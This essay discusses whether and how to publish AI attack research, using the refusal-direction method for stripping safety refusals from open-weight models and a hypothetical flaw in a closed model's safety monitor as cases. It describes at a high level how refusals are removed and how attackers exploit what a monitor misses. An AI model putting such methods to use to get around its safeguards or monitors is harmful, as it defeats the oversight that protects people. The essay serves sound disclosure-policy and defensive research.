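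Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could build one. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, but OpenAI had waited several. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, because they thought defenders needed to study what an attacker could do.

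Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosure often improves software security. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws themselves, so secrecy gives less protection.

They argue that misuse of AI is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no one can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but it would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real voices. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. The defenders are often large technology companies, whose own researchers might make the same discoveries without the publication.

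Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and many of their examples involve deceiving people. Weak refusal training is a technical flaw, but in an open-weight model it has less in common with a software bug than with another of their examples, a flaw in master-key locks. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy he knew of was for owners to replace the whole system, building by building, with one that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing such a flaw was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

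### The framework applied to two cases

The first case is the refusal direction in open-weight models, based on the facts as of 2024. In the second, which is hypothetical, an outside auditor finds that a closed model's activation monitor fails to flag one class of harmful requests. The table applies the framework's factors to each case.

| Factor | Refusal direction in open-weight models | Flaw in a closed model's monitor |
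|---|---|---|
| Would attackers discover it anyway? | Some would find the method, and many could get the same result by fine-tuning | Some might, by trial and error |
| Would they share it? | Yes, as tools and edited models | Yes, although wide sharing could alert the developer |
| Would they read and understand it? | Many would, especially with a tutorial | Yes, if the report gives examples |
| Is the publication sufficient for an attack? | Nearly, for someone with the weights and a suitable computer | Not always, because the model may still refuse |
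| Can attackers convert defensive knowledge? | Yes, by removing a direction that defenders monitor | Yes, by using what the monitor misses |
| Would defenders know anyway? | They knew refusal was fragile, but not about this mechanism | Perhaps not, if the monitor did well in earlier tests |
| Can defenders apply it? | Yes, when training new models | Yes, immediately |
| Would more people work on a solution? | Yes, because anyone can study an open model | Some, but only the developer can test the real system |
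| Is there an effective solution? | Only a partial one, since attackers can still fine-tune | Probably, by retraining the monitor or adding another check |
| Can the solution spread? | Not to copies people have already downloaded | Yes, to every user at once |
| How severe is the possible harm? | It depends on how capable open models are | It depends on the closed model, which may be more capable |

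The answers differ mainly because of the last two factors on the defenders' side. For the monitor, the auditor should tell the developer first and publish after the repair. Publishing earlier would give attackers a method that works. Once the monitor is repaired, the report is of little use against that service, and other companies can use it to check their own monitors.

No fix for the refusal-direction attack would have reached models people had already downloaded. Postponing publication would have delayed the benefits to both attackers and researchers without making those models safer. The decision to publish depends on how much the method gives attackers beyond what fine-tuning already does, and whether the scientific benefits and the improvements to future models outweigh the added risk.

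These conclusions depend mostly on whether someone can still act on a warning before attackers use the method. If the developer couldn't fix the monitor without flagging far too many harmless requests, publishing the attack would do lasting damage, much as it can for an open model. If a researcher found a way to remove refusals from an open-weight model that was about to be released, a private warning would be valuable because the developer could still strengthen the model or cancel the release.

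### Did publishing the refusal direction add any risk?

Arditi and colleagues addressed this question in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They argued that publishing introduced no new risk because people already knew how to undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning, theirs was not the first method for jailbreaking a model's weights, and the base models of every chat model they studied were public. In the full paper, however, they acknowledged that the method makes open models marginally easier to jailbreak.

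The second version is more accurate. Even the first post described the method as simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning, and the abstract of the conference version calls it "simpler and more efficient". Skilled attackers gained little because they could already use fine-tuning, but less skilled ones may have gained something.

Several commenters on the post doubted that the method was useful. One doubted that anyone who wanted to remove refusals and could use any technique would choose this one over carefully tuned fine-tuning. Nanda replied that a cheaper way to remove safeguards was a real result, though "the opposite of useful", and that he would want more tests before claiming confidently that this method was cheaper. Another commenter took the enthusiastic reception of a version of Llama 3 edited in this way as a sign that the method let people do something new or do an existing task faster.

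This dispute was about whether interpretability had achieved anything practical, but it also bears on the risk of misuse. Publishing the method gave attackers little beyond whatever advantage it had over fine-tuning, so the researchers could not consistently claim that this advantage was large in practice but irrelevant to misuse.

Their main argument for publishing has a similar weakness. If everyone already knew that fine-tuning could remove safeguards, then the defenders, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, had already been warned about open weights, and another demonstration added little. The main benefit of publishing was therefore the new understanding of how refusal works, which could help researchers build better defences.

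Another commenter objected to treating refusal as a safety matter, arguing that a model that does what its user asks is behaving as it should, and that refusals mostly enforce corporate policy. Nanda agreed that some refusals were silly, but he expected models to eventually be able to help terrorists make better biological weapons, and he wanted those models to resist jailbreaks. He didn't think any existing model was that capable.

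### Judging the decision by what was known in 2024

Publishing was defensible in April 2024. Fine-tuning could already remove refusals cheaply, anyone could download the base models, the chat models of the time could do only limited harm, and other researchers were close to the same discovery. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, the last reason would not count, but the other three are enough to support publishing the main finding.

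The reasoning was still incomplete. The researchers knew that their method was easier than fine-tuning, so they could have asked who would be able to use it but couldn't fine-tune a model. They hoped to inform decisions about releasing more powerful open models, so they could also have considered whether the method would work on those models. And they treated publishing the finding and publishing a notebook that anyone could run as a single choice, although the argument for publishing the finding was much stronger.

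Nanda later reviewed the decision in a comment on the post. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and that one such person could supply it to everyone else. "I was wrong on that one," he wrote, explaining that there was real demand for the method because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and other people made good libraries and tutorials for it.

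He still thinks that jailbroken open models would have been available even without the paper, and that its effect on research outweighs its other effects. He says it inspired at least some research at every leading AI company, and that for a time, people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to the field. But he isn't sure that greater awareness of how fragile safeguards are changed anything.

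Nanda was wrong about how many people would use the method, but he may have been right that they could have obtained similar models without it. The spread of abliterated models doesn't prove that publishing was a bad decision at the time. But it is evidence that an easier method can spread widely even when a cheap alternative exists, so researchers considering whether to publish similar methods can't dismiss the risk just by pointing to fine-tuning.

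### Warning developers first

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a weakness privately to whoever can fix it, agrees on a publication date, and publishes once the fix is in place or the date has passed. The deadline gives the developer more reason to act than if they could keep the report secret forever.

Suppose five people are already exploiting a flaw in a closed model's monitor, and publishing the flaw would raise that number to 200. Once the developer learns of the flaw, it needs seven days to fix it. If the researcher publishes immediately, attackers get 200 × 7 = 1,400 person-days of use. If the researcher reports the flaw privately, they get 5 × 7 = 35. If the researcher tells no one and the developer takes a year to find and fix it, they get 5 × 365 = 1,825. In this example, silence is worse than immediate publication, and a private report is far better than either.

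Barez and colleagues recommend that before researchers publish a detailed analysis of how a deployed model fails, they work with its developers to fix the problem. They also advise researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold them when warranted. Developers should use several independent kinds of safeguard. They may also test those safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work, and a system that passes such a test depends less on researchers keeping secrets.

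They don't think these risks justify restricting interpretability research itself. Openness lets others scrutinise and replicate results, and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. This distinction is sensible because the danger usually comes from specific details about specific models, and a general restriction would also block the work needed to repair those models.

Their advice does not say when withholding is warranted, but Shevlane and Dafoe's factors suggest an answer. The case for holding back the details is strong while a developer is preparing a fix. If no fix is possible, withholding makes sense only when the harm could be severe and attackers are unlikely to find the method themselves. The refusal direction attack met neither condition in 2024, but an equally simple way to restore dangerous knowledge that a developer had filtered out of a model might meet both.

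Private warnings are also harder to arrange for open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues would have had to contact the developers of five model families, and anyone might have built a product on one of those models.

### Delaying, leaving out code and sharing with a few

Delaying publication helps only if defenders use the time. Three months is plenty of time to retrain a probe and might be enough to add a new defence to a model still in training, but it would not protect a model that people have already downloaded. A delay can end early if someone else makes the same discovery, as happened when students at Brown University replicated GPT-2.

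Publishing a finding without code raises the skill needed to use it. Experts can still check the idea and build on it, but beginners have to wait until someone writes a tool. How long they wait depends on the method. The refusal direction is simple to calculate, so a competent programmer could work from the description alone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a publication without code often prompts further work that makes the method easier to use, and Nanda credits other people's libraries and tutorials with much of the demand. Leaving out the notebook in 2024 would probably have delayed the spread of abliteration by weeks or months, but not prevented it. For a method that takes a specialist team a year to implement, the delay could be much longer.

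Withholding code also makes results harder to check. One compromise is to share it with researchers who ask and can explain why they need it. The Grover team did something similar with the weights of the largest version of their model, which other researchers could request by email for several months before the team made them public. Someone has to assess the requests, though, and the process may favour researchers at well-known institutions.

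Some people would limit circulation much more. In the opinions collected by Hobbhahn and Chan, Nate Soares imagines a large community of interpretability researchers who share their work freely with one another but not with the world. Another contributor suggests confidentiality agreements, which might rest on honour rather than law. Selective sharing preserves some independent checking, and it suits a flaw that only a few companies can repair. It works less well for a whole field, because newcomers couldn't learn from the results, outsiders couldn't question them, and a group large enough to do good research would have many members who might leak them.

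| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | Refusal direction (2024) | Monitor flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time to prepare a fix | Others learn of the problem later | Little help for existing models | Very useful |
| Findings without code | Beginners have to wait for a tool | Results are harder to check | Some help, for a short time | Useful if the report also omits working examples |
| Sharing with selected groups | Defenders can work on the problem in private | Outsiders can't check the work, and members may leak it | Useful for planning new models | Very useful until the repair |

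Researchers can combine these options. For the monitor flaw, the auditor could tell the developer and a few companies with similar systems, wait for the fix, and then publish an explanation without the prompts that worked. For the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues could have published the finding and their measurements, and given the code to researchers on request.

Researchers who publish an attack method could also release something to help defenders at the same time. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those first. Releasing a detector needs some care, however, because attackers may use it to practise evading detection. The Grover team found that articles their detector had missed were harder to detect afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of the new articles. A company could explain how it trains its probes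 without releasing the ones it uses.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure

Hobbhahn and Chan worry mainly that interpretability will help companies build more powerful AI, not that it will help people jailbreak existing models. Their advice is still useful for attack research. They recommend that researchers be cautious by default, decide which readers they need to reach, weigh each project's benefits against its risks, and ask someone more experienced if they are unsure. They tell beginners without a mentor not to worry much, since a first project is unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

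They list four levels of publication, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. A private document for a small circle of trusted people.
2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where many readers care about AI safety.
3. A paper on a public preprint server.
4. A paper at a major academic conference.

They suggest sharing work with a high potential to advance capabilities only at the first level initially, and publishing low-risk work widely.

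Risk estimates that focus on capabilities need revising for attack methods. They rate foundational insights as the most dangerous, because these could lead to better architectures, and rate probes and newly found circuits as low risk. But the refusal direction did little to make models more capable, and it turned out to be very useful for removing safeguards. A paper on probes may pose no capabilities risk yet reveal what a company's monitor misses. Researchers should therefore assess the risk of advancing capabilities separately from the risk of helping attackers, and a low score on one shouldn't excuse a high score on the other.

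The levels also separate audiences less well than they appear to. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a forum post can go viral, and this is roughly what happened with the refusal direction. The forum post and its notebook were enough to produce the abliterated version of Llama 3 70B that Volkov cites, which appeared before Arditi and colleagues had published their full paper.

Two contributors to the essay would rather settle the question earlier, when researchers choose their projects. Stephen Casper argues that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Nanda wrote in 2023 that most research that could directly cause harm if published probably isn't worth doing, although he opposed secrecy and thought "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for the field. This advice works when a project sets out to find an attack, but it would not have stopped the refusal project, which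 set out to understand a circuit and produced a jailbreak only as a fallback. Researchers who study safeguards may therefore need to decide in advance whom they will consult if they find a way to disable one.
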